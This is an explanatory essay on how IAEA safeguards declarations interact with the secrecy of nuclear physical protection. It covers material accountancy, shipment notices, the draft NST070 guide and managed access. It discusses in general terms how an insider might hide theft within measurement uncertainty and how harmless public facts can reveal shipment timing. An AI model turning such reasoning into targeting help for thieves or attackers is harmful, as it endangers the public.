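# IAEA safeguards declarations and the secrecy of nuclear physical protection

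## What nuclear safeguards and physical protection each do

Nuclear safeguards and physical protection both aim to prevent the misuse of uranium and plutonium. Safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a state's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Physical protection is the guards, fences, alarms and security rules that a state uses to prevent theft of its material and sabotage of its plants. IAEA inspectors need the state to disclose where its material is and how much it has, but the people who guard the material would mostly prefer to keep both secret from outsiders.

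### The treaty and the agreements under it

Most safeguards today are based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The IAEA (2022) summarises the treaty's terms in its safeguards glossary. Five parties that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, all parties keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, undertake to share the technology, and commit to negotiating in good faith towards disarmament. As a check, Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept its safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though all have volunteered some facilities for safeguards.

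The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153, is the template for these comprehensive safeguards agreements. A state that signs one accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its territory or anywhere under its control. The safeguards procedures do not cover ore still in mining or processing, and the IAEA exempts small amounts of material on request, up to a kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent in enriched uranium. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine propulsion, once it has made an arrangement with the IAEA.

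For two decades inspectors concentrated on the material that states had declared. In the early 1990s, the IAEA learned that some states with comprehensive agreements, above all Iraq, had undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the Board of Governors, the agency's 35-member governing body, responded in February 1992 by affirming that inspectors had to verify that declarations were both correct and complete. The IAEA already had the authority to verify completeness, but only limited tools for doing so.

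In 1997 the Board therefore approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that concludes one also reports on its uranium mines, on fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and on its trade in specialised equipment. Inspectors also get access to more kinds of location. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols.

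### One accounting cycle

Under INFCIRC/153, material accountancy, the bookkeeping of nuclear material, is the safeguards measure "of fundamental importance", and seals and cameras complement it. A state must give the IAEA accounting reports, design information and enough access to check both. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) sets out these obligations for Iran.

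Before the first cycle, the state sets up a national accounting system and sends the IAEA an initial inventory, due 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. The state also completes a design information questionnaire for each facility, describing its location, its purpose and how material flows through it. The IAEA uses these descriptions to define material balance areas, each covering all or part of a plant, where the operator can measure all the material that enters, leaves and remains.

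The operator keeps a ledger for each area, batch by batch, down to the gram for plutonium and enriched uranium. When a batch arrives, leaves or changes, as when fuel burns up in a reactor, the state sends the IAEA an inventory change report within 30 days after the end of that month. A shipment on the first of March can appear in the IAEA's records as late as the end of April.

From time to time, typically once a year, the operator measures everything actually present. The state reports the result within another 30 days, along with the difference between the ledger and the measurement. Leaving aside disagreements between a shipper's scales and a receiver's, the sum is:

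material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory

A hypothetical plant opens the year with 400 kg of uranium-235, receives 250 kg and ships 230 kg, so its books show 420 kg. The operator measures 419 kg, leaving 1 kg unaccounted for. Nobody need have taken it, because every scale and chemical assay has some error. A 1 kg gap is unremarkable if the combined measurement uncertainty is 0.8 kg, but the operator would have to explain it if the uncertainty were 0.1 kg. The operator, the state and the IAEA each compare the gap with the expected error in this way.

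A state that wanted to cheat could overstate shipments, understate receipts, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another site for the duration of an inspection. The IAEA lists all of these as concealment methods. Inspectors therefore compare the state's reports with the plant's own records, count and measure items themselves, send samples to a laboratory, and examine seals and camera footage. On routine inspections, they are allowed to visit only the strategic points agreed beforehand. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and smaller sites such as hospitals and universities.

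Even when an operator reports honestly, accountancy cannot reliably detect a loss that falls within its measurement uncertainty. A plant that processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with an uncertainty of 1% on its balance, could not distinguish an 80 kg loss from measurement error. By the IAEA's measure, 80 kg is enough for ten bombs. Safeguards at large plants that handle material as powder or liquid therefore rely heavily on seals, cameras and more frequent balances.

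At the end of the cycle, the IAEA states how much material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is. It also draws a yearly conclusion for the state as a whole. If the state has only a comprehensive agreement in force, this conclusion covers declared material. When an Additional Protocol is also in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states in its report for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63.

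If a state's nuclear material accounts do not balance, the IAEA can ask for clarification or seek a special inspection. If that does not resolve the matter, it goes to the Board, which can report the state to the United Nations Security Council. Under INFCIRC/153, the Board can do this if the IAEA "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, even without finding that the state diverted anything. A state that merely stops reporting to the IAEA can therefore be referred to the Security Council, just like a state that inspectors catch diverting material.

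### How much, and how soon

The declared aim of safeguards is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. Both phrases have technical meanings. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235. The 25 kg counts only that isotope, so at 60% enrichment a significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium. A significant quantity allows for losses in manufacture and is not the same as a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

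Timeliness depends on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into metal bomb parts. Assuming that the necessary workshops exist and that the state has already rehearsed the process, the IAEA's estimates run as follows:

| Starting material | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks |
| Either, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
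| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detection should roughly match these conversion times, and may be longer where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material. For unirradiated highly enriched uranium, the traditional goal is one month. Monthly reports that may lag by two months cannot meet that goal, so inspectors have to visit between inventories. One month also does not quite match the IAEA's own table, because a state that started with metal could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the detection deadline. In that case safeguards mainly deter, through the likelihood of discovery, and give other governments little time to intervene.

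### Physical protection

Physical protection addresses a different risk, that someone will steal material or sabotage a plant against the wishes of the state that owns it. A protection system has to detect intruders and slow them down enough for an armed response to stop them before they reach their target. It also has to guard against insiders, such as employees. Bunn, Holgate and colleagues describe a failure of each kind in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters in their sixties broke into the Y-12 site in Tennessee, which holds highly enriched uranium. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium, and the case was still unsolved when they wrote some years later.

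The main treaty is the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. At first its protection requirements covered only material in international transport. In 2005 the parties adopted an amendment that extends those requirements to material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to nuclear facilities. The amendment took effect in 2016 and binds the states that have joined it. It leaves responsibility for physical protection entirely with the state and creates no inspectorate.

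INFCIRC/225, a set of IAEA recommendations now in its fifth revision, of 2011, covers physical protection in detail. That revision was the first to recommend defences against cyberattack and insiders, and regular mock assaults on a site to test its guards. It also sets out how a state should define a *design basis threat*, which is a description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, skills and possible help from inside. The operator designs the defences to meet this threat, and the regulator judges them against it.

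The weak point is that each state writes its own description of the threat. A government that imagines three men with pistols will approve a much lighter defence than one that imagines a trained squad with a drone. Bunn and colleagues want the next revision to recommend that each state count every capability adversaries have shown in its region, as well as plausible ones not yet seen. That would narrow the state's discretion, although the text would still be a recommendation.

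Outside review happens only at a state's request, when the IAEA sends foreign experts to compare the state's rules and sites with the guidance. The IAEA ran 85 of these missions between 1996 and 2019. When Bunn and colleagues wrote, only five countries had published any results from recent missions.

### The two side by side

| | Safeguards | Physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The state itself | Thieves, saboteurs, disloyal staff |
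| Who checks | IAEA inspectors, by right | The national regulator; foreign experts if invited |
| Legal force | A binding agreement with the IAEA, with possible referral to the Security Council | A binding convention in general terms; voluntary recommendations for the detail |

*International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (Johnston and Maerli, 2003) describes the practical consequences of this difference in adversary. In physical protection, the defender owns the building, employs the staff and built the fence. An IAEA inspector has none of these advantages. His camera hangs on a wall that belongs to the state he is checking, the workers who would stop a thief might help their government hide a diversion if ordered to, and the fence is no obstacle to a state that holds the keys. Johnston and Maerli put the resources of a cheating state at a million to a billion times those of a small criminal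 group. The figure is rhetorical, but the state surely has more resources, which supports their complaint that the IAEA had borrowed American security seals with little modification.

Their account of the law is out of date because they wrote before the 2005 amendment. They also described INFCIRC/225 as completely voluntary, which is still formally true but understates its influence. More than 30 states have pledged to "meet the intent" of its recommendations, and supplier states treat adequate protection as a condition of nuclear exports. The United States sends its own reviewers to look at security in countries that receive its material. None of this gives the IAEA a right to inspect the guards at any facility.

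Some of the confusion between the two systems comes from the word "safeguards". In American usage it often covers domestic security. When US officials speak of "safeguards and security", "safeguards" means a facility's own control and accounting of material to guard against theft. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and labels protected details of physical security "Safeguards Information". The IAEA never uses the word for guards or fences. Its inspectors do not guard material, and the agency has no responsibility for a state's protection system.

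### What they share

Safeguards and physical protection both depend on the same nuclear material accounting records. An employee who carries out a few grams at a time may never trip an alarm, but with good measurements the losses build up as material unaccounted for. In safeguards reports, the code for "other loss" covers both theft and irretrievable accidental loss. A state must also report to the IAEA without delay if it suspects a loss above an agreed limit, or if a change to a container or building has made unauthorized removal possible. IAEA guidance tells governments that cooperation on safeguards strengthens their nuclear security, which is correct in this respect.

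Physical protection also supports safeguards. An inspector's count is more reliable if nobody could have tampered with the stock since the last visit, and INFCIRC/225 recommends that operators protect their accounting computers, as well as their alarms, from cyberattack. But a material balance closed once a year cannot detect a theft as it happens. Accounting records precise enough to reveal a missing batch also show where the remaining batches are, which makes the records themselves worth stealing.

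## Information that must be declared and also protected

The accounting records are among the information that a state must declare to the IAEA and also protect from thieves and saboteurs. Information falls into this category if the state's safeguards agreement requires the state to declare it and someone could compromise nuclear security by obtaining or altering it without authority. The agreements follow one template, so the duty to declare is much the same everywhere. But each government decides what to keep secret, so the category is larger in some states than in others.

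### What counts as sensitive

The IAEA's newest guide on what to keep secret, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), is still a draft. Better known by its working number, NST070, it would replace the IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015). By September 2025 the draft had reached Step 12 of the IAEA's procedure, final clearance and editing. GRS's *NST070*, a status page kept by a German nuclear safety organisation, still showed that step in early 2026. StJohn-Green and a colleague also treat the guide as a draft in *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, a 2026 conference paper. Even after publication, the guide will be advisory only. Each state sets its own secrecy levels, and the guide's long table of examples is meant as an illustration.

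The draft defines sensitive information as information, in any form, whose unauthorised disclosure, modification, alteration, destruction or denial of use could compromise nuclear security. This covers more than secrecy, since an insider who changes an inventory figure does harm even if nobody outside the plant learns the true one. The draft therefore calls on states to protect the integrity (accuracy) and availability (access) of information as well as its confidentiality.

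The guide's examples of sensitive information include details of the location and transport of nuclear material, and the quantity and form of material in use or storage, "including nuclear material accounting information". A footnote adds that, for the purposes of the guide, nuclear security includes material accountancy. In comments that the IAEA (2025) collected on an earlier version, Japan's nuclear regulator suggested deleting the footnote because it was unclear why accountancy should be singled out. The footnote is still in the September text. It brings the ledgers behind every safeguards report under the guide's rule that people should see sensitive information only if their job requires it.

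### One store, field by field

A hypothetical store in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement holds 100 kg of uranium enriched to 50%, as oxide powder in sealed cans. The uranium contains 50 kg of uranium-235, or two significant quantities.

The IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* (2024) for separate stores has 32 numbered items, and many of the answers need maps or drawings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues the form to American operators, estimates that completing it takes 360 hours. The table below compares what the state must declare about the invented store with the ratings in the draft guide. "Keep secret" means that the information should be kept confidential under the draft guide. It does not imply a particular classification level.

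| Information | Must the state declare it? | Draft guide | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Yes: address, and maps of the perimeter, roads and railways | Not sensitive if the map shows no interior detail | Any attacker, but online maps already show it |
| Building and room | Yes: a description of each storage area | Keep secret | Thieves, saboteurs, an attacking state |
| Quantity | Yes: batch by batch, to the gram | Keep secret and protect from alteration | A thief comparing targets; an insider hiding a theft |
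| Chemical form | Yes | Keep secret and protect from alteration | A would-be bomb-maker; a saboteur who wants to spread the material |
| Layout | Yes: fences, access, the routes that material follows | Keep secret | Thieves and saboteurs |
| Shipment dates | In part: usual frequency, and advance notice of larger international transfers | Keep secret | Hijackers |
| Measurement error | Yes, for each measurement point | Keep secret | A patient insider |
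| Guard numbers | No item for them | Keep secret | An armed group |
| Response times | No item for them | Keep secret | An armed group |

The draft's main text lists the location of nuclear material as sensitive, while its table of examples rates a general map of a nuclear site as not sensitive. The two ratings are consistent because they concern different levels of detail. Anybody can find the site, but few people know which building and room hold the material, and the draft treats that finer detail as sensitive.

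Chemical form matters to a thief because oxide takes longer than metal to turn into bomb parts. Powder is also easier to scatter than metal, which makes it more attractive to someone who only wants to contaminate an area.

The form covers the random and systematic errors of the operator's measurements because the IAEA needs them to judge a discrepancy in the material accounts. But an insider who knows that the uncertainty on a yearly balance is 0.8 kg also knows roughly how much he can remove before anyone investigates. The draft guide recommends protecting such data for this reason, whether they describe one instrument or the whole site.

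The American form has no item for guard numbers or response times, which are probably what an armed group would most want to know, but item 25 covers "basic measures for physical protection". INFCIRC/153 does not mention physical protection in its list of design information, and the word "basic" lets the state decide how much to write. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, includes the same line in its version of the form, and Indonesia's research agency, BRIN, instructs staff in its 2024 training slides to state the physical protection of each storage area. People who defend safeguards by saying that the IAEA holds nothing about security therefore slightly overstate their case. The agency does not need the guards' rota or the plan for repelling an attack, but a completed questionnaire shows where the fences are and may describe the locks and alarms.

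The draft guide goes further and names the design information questionnaire among the documents to keep secret. One part of the IAEA therefore requires states to hand over a document that another part describes as useful to criminals, though the IAEA does not publish the answers. The IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* (2013), an earlier version of the form, is marked "confidential when completed". According to a note on the form, the IAEA regards the answers as safeguards-confidential, and the marking is unrelated to US security classification. A completed form can therefore fall under both the state's secrecy rules and the IAEA's.

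### Whether secrecy excuses a state from declaring

A government that would rather not declare a store might cite two provisions of the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* that seem to support its position. Under Fundamental Principle L, states should protect the confidentiality of information whose unauthorised disclosure could compromise physical protection. Under Article 6(2), the convention does not require states to provide information that would jeopardise their security or the protection of their material.

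Neither provision releases the government from its safeguards duties. Principle L concerns *unauthorised* disclosure, and a report that a treaty obliges the state to make is authorised. Article 6(2) limits only what states must provide under the convention itself. Article 2(4)(a) leaves little doubt that the safeguards duties still apply, because it preserves the parties' other obligations under international law, including those under a safeguards agreement. On this reading, a state can comply with both bodies of law by declaring the store to the IAEA and keeping the declaration from everybody else.

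The convention also covers this kind of sharing. Article 6(1) requires parties to protect information they receive in confidence from one another. If they give information in confidence to an international organisation, "steps shall be taken" to keep it confidential. The rule on international organisations was in the original convention, and the 2005 amendment extended it to states outside the convention. The amendment also added that a party may share information it received in confidence from another party with third parties only if that other party consents.

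Article 6(1) gives only limited support for safeguards declarations. It does not specify who must take the steps to protect confidentiality, and it sets no standard for them. The rest of the paragraph covers information that states exchange for physical protection, while declarations go to the IAEA under a different agreement with its own confidentiality clause. Article 6(1) does show that the governments that wrote the protection rules thought a state could give information to an international body in confidence without compromising protection. They also provided for such disclosures in the amended Article 5, under which a state whose material has been stolen is to inform the IAEA where appropriate.

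The IAEA's draft guide takes the same approach in more practical terms. It accepts that states often need to share sensitive information with international organisations, and advises them to conclude an agreement first, so that the recipient protects the information as strictly as the state of origin would. When deciding whether to share, states should first follow national law, then weigh the benefits against the risks. The guide says less about safeguards. Its passages on coordination with other fields name nuclear safety, police, customs and intelligence agencies, but not safeguards authorities. It mentions safeguards mainly as a separate reason why an operator might treat something as sensitive. The guide lists the questionnaire among the things to protect, but gives only general advice about sending it to the IAEA. A paragraph added before publication could fill that gap.

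### Notice of international shipments

The duties to declare information and to protect it come closest to conflicting over transport. Material on a road has fewer physical barriers around it than material in a vault, and an attacker who knows the date of a shipment can choose where to strike. The draft guide therefore lists transport security plans, including routes and times, as information to keep secret. It suggests using code words for details that are sensitive only briefly, when nothing better is practical. But under INFCIRC/153, a state must inform the IAEA of many international shipments before they leave.

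The duty applies to transfers of more than one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × (enrichment)²

At 50% enrichment the multiplier is 0.25, so the invented store reaches the threshold at 4 kg of uranium, which is 8% of a significant quantity. For reactor fuel enriched to 4%, the threshold is 625 kg. A state cannot avoid the duty by splitting a consignment, because shipments to the same country within three months count together.

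Suppose the state agrees to export 20 kg from the store, and workers will begin packing on 1 June. The notice must normally reach the IAEA at least two weeks earlier, by 18 May. It identifies the material and gives its expected quantity and composition, the material balance area it will leave and the destination country. It also gives the dates and places of packing, the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival, and the point at which the receiving state takes over responsibility. The receiving state sends its own notice with the expected arrival date, the delivery address and the day it intends to unpack.

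The IAEA learns from the two notices where the journey starts and ends and roughly when it will happen, but not the route, the vehicle, the escort or the hour of departure. The approximate dates would still help a hijacker. If they are accurate to within three days, a lookout near the gate would have to watch for less than a week, when it might otherwise take months.

Advance notice gives inspectors time to measure and seal the material before it leaves the country, and to check it as it is unpacked at its destination. A report after the shipment would be safer, but once the cans are abroad, nobody can verify what was packed. The inspectors who apply the seals therefore need to know the date, which satisfies the draft guide's test for access.

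INFCIRC/153 also provides ways to reduce the exposure. The state and the IAEA may agree on different procedures for advance notification, and the dates of dispatch and arrival need only be approximate. Inspectors may not delay the shipment, so inspection does not leave the cans waiting on a loading dock.

The template has no equivalent notice for shipments within a country. The IAEA learns of those only from the later inventory change report. By then, the date of a single shipment is useless to a hijacker, but a list of the last thirty might show that they always leave on a Tuesday. The draft guide recommends protecting old information for as long as it remains relevant.

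The interests of safeguards and physical protection coincide when something goes wrong in transit. A state must immediately report a suspected loss, including one during an international transfer, where a significant delay counts as a warning sign. The IAEA could make little use of such a report if it did not already know about the shipment.

### How harmless entries add up

The shipment dates are an example of aggregation, in which individually harmless facts become sensitive when combined. The draft guide recommends classifying a collection more strictly than its parts when the connections between them would reveal something new to an adversary.

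Suppose public documents show that the invented store handles 60 kg of uranium a year, that its standard transport package holds at most 5 kg, and where its only gate is. The draft guide's table rates throughput, general package design and site maps as not sensitive. A neighbour then notices a heavy vehicle arriving under escort on the first Monday of every month. Twelve deliveries totalling 60 kg a year average 5 kg each, which is one full package. The neighbour can now work out what the lorry is carrying and when the next one is due, without having seen any secret documents.

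StJohn-Green argues that the 2015 guide offered no good solution to this problem because it treated information much like nuclear material, as something to be identified, marked and locked in a safe. Locking up a document doesn't stop somebody from reaching the same conclusion from other sources. The paper adds that large language models speed up such inferences because they can combine large amounts of scattered public data, but it describes no test of this at a real plant. The arithmetic above can be done without AI, and the slow part has always been finding the pieces of information.

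Aggregation matters a great deal for the IAEA because compiling lists is part of its job. Under INFCIRC/153, it keeps a single inventory of all the safeguarded material in each state. Someone who obtained the entry for one store would know only about that store. With the full inventory, they could compare stores and look for the one with the most material in the most convenient form. With the inventories of many states, they could also choose the country with the weakest police.

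A total can be less sensitive than a list of the entries it combines. The draft guide rates a site's total material unaccounted for in a year as not sensitive, provided that the figure does not reveal which part of the site it came from. Many states publish such totals. The guide gives the same rating to aggregate quantities of radioactive waste. However, a total conceals individual quantities only if it combines several of them. If the invented state has only one store, its national total of highly enriched uranium is also the inventory of a building that people can find on a map. Published totals therefore conceal less about small nuclear programmes than about large ones.

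### Do safeguards weaken physical protection?

The worry behind all this can be set out as a short argument:

1. Safeguards require a state to declare where its nuclear material is.
2. Knowing where the material is helps an attacker.
3. Every additional holder of the information makes a leak more likely.
4. Therefore safeguards weaken physical protection.

Safeguards declarations give the location of nuclear material, although the precision varies. Routine accounting reports assign each batch to a material balance area, which may be an entire plant, and the IAEA can combine several areas or sites into one for its own accounts. The design information questionnaire and inspections narrow the location down to a room. INFCIRC/153 limits the agency to the minimum information it needs, and inspectors can sometimes work under managed access, which keeps certain details from them. The location must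 still be declared because inspectors have to find the containers to count them.

How much a location helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker knows. The addresses of most large nuclear sites are public, so declaring them gives nothing away. The same is not true of the building and room, of a small store unknown outside the government, or of material that has recently moved. An armed group would still need the guard numbers and response times, which the state does not have to declare, but a state planning an air strike could do without them. The physical-protection convention is little help against such a strike because it does not govern the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict.

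The claim about additional holders can be made exact. If P is the chance that the information leaks from the people who already have it, and q is the chance that it leaks from a new holder, and if the two are independent, then:

added risk = q × (1 − P)

This illustration assumes that each person who holds a piece of information has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. If three officials know which room holds the uranium, the chance of a leak is 2.97%. Telling one more person raises it to 3.94%, an increase of about a third. If 200 employees already know, the chance is about 87%, and one more person adds only 0.13 of a percentage point. For a published address, the chance is already 100%, so a declaration adds nothing. The claim therefore holds only for real secrets. Most of the information in the table lies somewhere between a secret and a published fact, because a working plant has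 operators, regulators, contractors and hauliers who know a good deal about it.

Defenders of safeguards reply that telling one authorised body is very different from publishing. This is a reasonable point, since the IAEA has a legal duty of confidentiality and its staff are supposed to see only what they need. But actual leaks have shown that the risk is not zero. A capable spy will look for the weakest holder of the information, so it matters whether the agency protects the file less well than the ministry does. A successful theft from the agency could also expose many states at once.

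The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were entirely true, because they describe only a drawback of safeguards. Safeguards also give a state a second set of books, kept by people the plant's employees do not control. Suppose a worker at the invented store steals a can holding 2 kg of uranium and changes the plant's ledger from 100 kg to 98 kg. The IAEA's books still show 100 kg, because it has received no report of a shipment. Twice a year it sends the state a statement of what each material balance area should contain, which will not match the ledger. To hide the theft, the worker would have to get a false shipment into the state's reports, and the IAEA would then look for the matching receipt elsewhere.

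This benefit has limits. The statement may arrive six months after the theft, and by then the uranium could be anywhere. If the worker leaves both sets of books alone and refills the can with something else, only a measurement will reveal the theft. Still, although declaring an inventory makes it somewhat less secret, the outside copy makes it considerably harder to falsify, and falsified records are one of the main dangers in the draft guide's entries on inventories.

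Whether safeguards do more to help or harm physical protection depends on the site. They very probably help more than they harm at an ordinary fuel plant, where the location is public and the main threat is a dishonest employee. The argument that safeguards conflict with protection is much stronger for a small, hidden stock whose owner expects an air attack, because the location may be the only thing the attacker lacks, and a second set of accounts doesn't protect the material from bombing.

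## Limits on what inspectors may collect and take away

If each additional holder of a secret makes a leak more likely, the simplest precaution is to give the IAEA fewer secrets. The safeguards agreements restrict what the agency may ask for, where it may keep especially sensitive drawings, which inspectors may enter the country, and what those inspectors may see at a site. All of these limits make verification somewhat harder, because inspectors can check only what they can read, see or measure.

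### Asking for the minimum

Under paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA "shall require only the minimum amount of information and data" that it needs to carry out its responsibilities. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), which covers agreements about particular plants or shipments, had already applied this rule to reviews of a plant's design.

The IAEA may collect only the information it needs for safeguards, even if that information is sensitive. Inspectors may ask for batch weights, for example, although these would help a thief, but not for the guards' rota. A state that wants to withhold an answer has to argue that inspectors can do their job without it, not just that it would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

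Paragraph 8 does not specify who decides how much information is the minimum. For ordinary plants, the standard questionnaire mostly settles this in advance. If the state and the IAEA still disagree, the state can ask the Board to consider the question, and either side can take most disputes to arbitration.

An agency that follows this rule collects only what it needs to detect the cheating it expects, so it tends to miss other kinds. This became clear in Iraq, where before 1991 inspectors visited the declared parts of the Tuwaitha research centre while undeclared work went on in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors had asked for what they needed to check the declared material, and the neighbouring buildings were irrelevant to that. The Additional Protocol partly corrects this by requiring a state that concludes one to describe every building on a nuclear site in general terms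 and supply a map.

### Leaving the drawings at the plant

Paragraph 8 also requires the IAEA to be prepared to examine design information on a state's premises if the state asks and regards the information as "being of particular sensitivity". The state does not then have to send the information to Vienna, provided that inspectors can readily consult it again.

At the hypothetical store described earlier, the state might complete most of the questionnaire but keep the detailed floor plan in a cabinet on site. An inspector would read the plan there, walk through the building with it, decide where to put seals and cameras, and return it. Someone who later broke into the IAEA's files could find the store's address and inventory, but not the floor plan.

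On-premises examination protects only design information. The accounting reports still go to Vienna, so the IAEA always has a record of the quantity and form of the material, and inspectors can still remember what they saw. The practice therefore helps most against a thief or saboteur who needs the layout, and much less against an attacking state that wants to know which site holds the most uranium. The Additional Protocol applies the same idea to electronic data, requiring that arrangements for transmitting camera and instrument readings to the IAEA take account of the need to protect especially sensitive design information.

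When the state keeps the only copy of a plan at the plant, IAEA analysts cannot compare it with a new satellite photograph or last year's version. The state could also replace a page between visits unless inspectors seal the file. If inspectors lose access to the plant, they lose access to the drawings too. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that in June 2025 the IAEA became unable to carry out safeguards at the sites that Israel and the United States had attacked. Any papers that the IAEA had left at Iran's enrichment plants were then out of its reach.

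Under 10 CFR 75.13, *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides which commercial documents to withhold from the IAEA. The NRC forwards everything by default, but a company may ask it not to send particularly sensitive information that the company customarily keeps confidential. The company must make the request when it submits the information, identify the document or passage concerned, and give full reasons.

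The NRC then weighs the company's legitimate concerns against the US commitment to cooperate with the IAEA. It also considers the IAEA's own duty to protect secrets, which makes refusing the company's request easier to justify. If the NRC grants the request, it chooses a place where IAEA staff can readily examine the information. The regulation names only the owner's competitive position as a concern, although a company could presumably cite physical protection too.

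The NRC handles requests for this treatment separately from requests to withhold a document from the public, and a decision to withhold it from the public does not necessarily keep it from the IAEA.

The regulation's last paragraph goes further than paragraph 8 by letting the NRC decide, where the safeguards agreements permit, that the IAEA will neither receive certain information nor examine it anywhere. This power does not cover the accounting reports.

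### Choosing the inspectors

A state also has some control over who learns its secrets. Under the INFCIRC/153 template, the Director General must send the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also object at any time after accepting an inspector, and the template does not require it to give a reason. The Additional Protocol speeds up acceptance by treating a state that does not reply within three months as having consented.

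The right to object to an inspector makes sense as a protective measure. A government may suspect that an inspector works for a foreign intelligence service but be unable to prove it without exposing its own sources. Objecting lets it keep that person out quietly. The right also allows a government to remove inspectors because they are good at their jobs, or because it is angry with their home countries.

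In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent to several senior inspectors. Axios' *IAEA* (2023) quoted Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, who said the decision removed about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. VOA, a US state-funded broadcaster, cited a diplomatic source who put the number of inspectors removed at eight. If both figures are right, the core group had about 24 members. A diplomat quoted by Reuters, in a report carried by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, said Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors. The team already had no Americans or Britons.

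Iran described the move as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. This complaint did not concern how the eight inspectors handled information. In an IAEA statement, Grossi condemned the decision as "disproportionate and unprecedented". The agency later reported that the decision had "directly and seriously affected" its work.

Iran was nevertheless using a right that its agreement gave it, and the remedy against overuse is weak. The Director General first has to propose replacements. Only a "repeated refusal" that would impede inspections goes to the Board, and the template doesn't define how many refusals that takes. A state that accepts some newcomers can therefore remove experienced inspectors for years without clearly meeting that standard. An inspector who has walked through a hall twenty times is more likely to notice a new pipe than a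 newcomer, even a competent one.

### A managed-access visit

Article 7 of the IAEA's model Additional Protocol also entitles a state to limit inspectors' access inside a building, which is called managed access. The state can request this to stop the spread of information useful to weapon-makers, meet safety or physical protection requirements, or protect commercial secrets. But the limits must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

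Suppose the site of the invented store also has a workshop, which the state has declared as a place for repairing fuel-handling machines. A satellite photograph shows new ventilation ducts on the roof, and the IAEA suspects that somebody may be processing uranium inside. Before asking for access, it must normally give the state a chance to explain. The state replies that it has installed a paint booth. The IAEA wants to check this, so it sends written notice of a visit, with its reasons and a list of what the inspectors intend to do. It must give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough if the inspectors are already on the site for an inspection.

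The state asks for managed access because the site's alarm room is at one end of the workshop and the main hall contains a cutting machine whose design belongs to a foreign supplier. The two sides agree on a route that enters through the loading door, crosses the hall and returns the same way. Staff cover the machine's cutting head and control panel with a sheet, leaving its base, cables and pipes in view.

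The state may send an escort on the day of the visit, as long as the escort does not delay the inspectors. The inspectors follow the ducts and confirm that they lead to a paint booth. They hold a radiation detector against the sheet, which gamma rays pass through easily. They wipe cloths over the floor, the ducts and the outside of the machine, and send the cloths to a laboratory that can identify microscopic uranium particles. They can do all this without seeing the cutting head.

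The alarm room is harder to check because the inspectors cannot go in. The building is 40 metres long on the outside. The inspectors measure the hall at 31 metres, and the state says the alarm room is 8 metres long, which leaves a metre for the walls. If the hall had measured only 24 metres, 7 metres of the building would be unexplained. The state would then have to offer more evidence, such as a look from the doorway with the screens switched off, or a wipe sample from the room's air outlet.

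In a simpler example from the IAEA's guidance for states, the agreed route avoids dangerous areas but still lets inspectors understand thoroughly what a building is for. Under the guidance, the state must ultimately give them enough access to fulfil the purpose of the visit.

Whether a limit is acceptable depends on what the inspectors are trying to find out. In the example, the sheet does little harm because they are looking for uranium. If they had wanted to know whether the machine could make centrifuge parts, they would most have needed to see the cutting head. They would have learned very little from wiping the floor, because a machine that cuts aluminium or steel leaves no uranium behind.

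Article 7 gives neither side the final word on what counts as credible assurance. The state controls access, so inspectors cannot force it to uncover an item. But the IAEA decides what to conclude and can leave its question open, which gives a state that wants the broader conclusion a reason to compromise.

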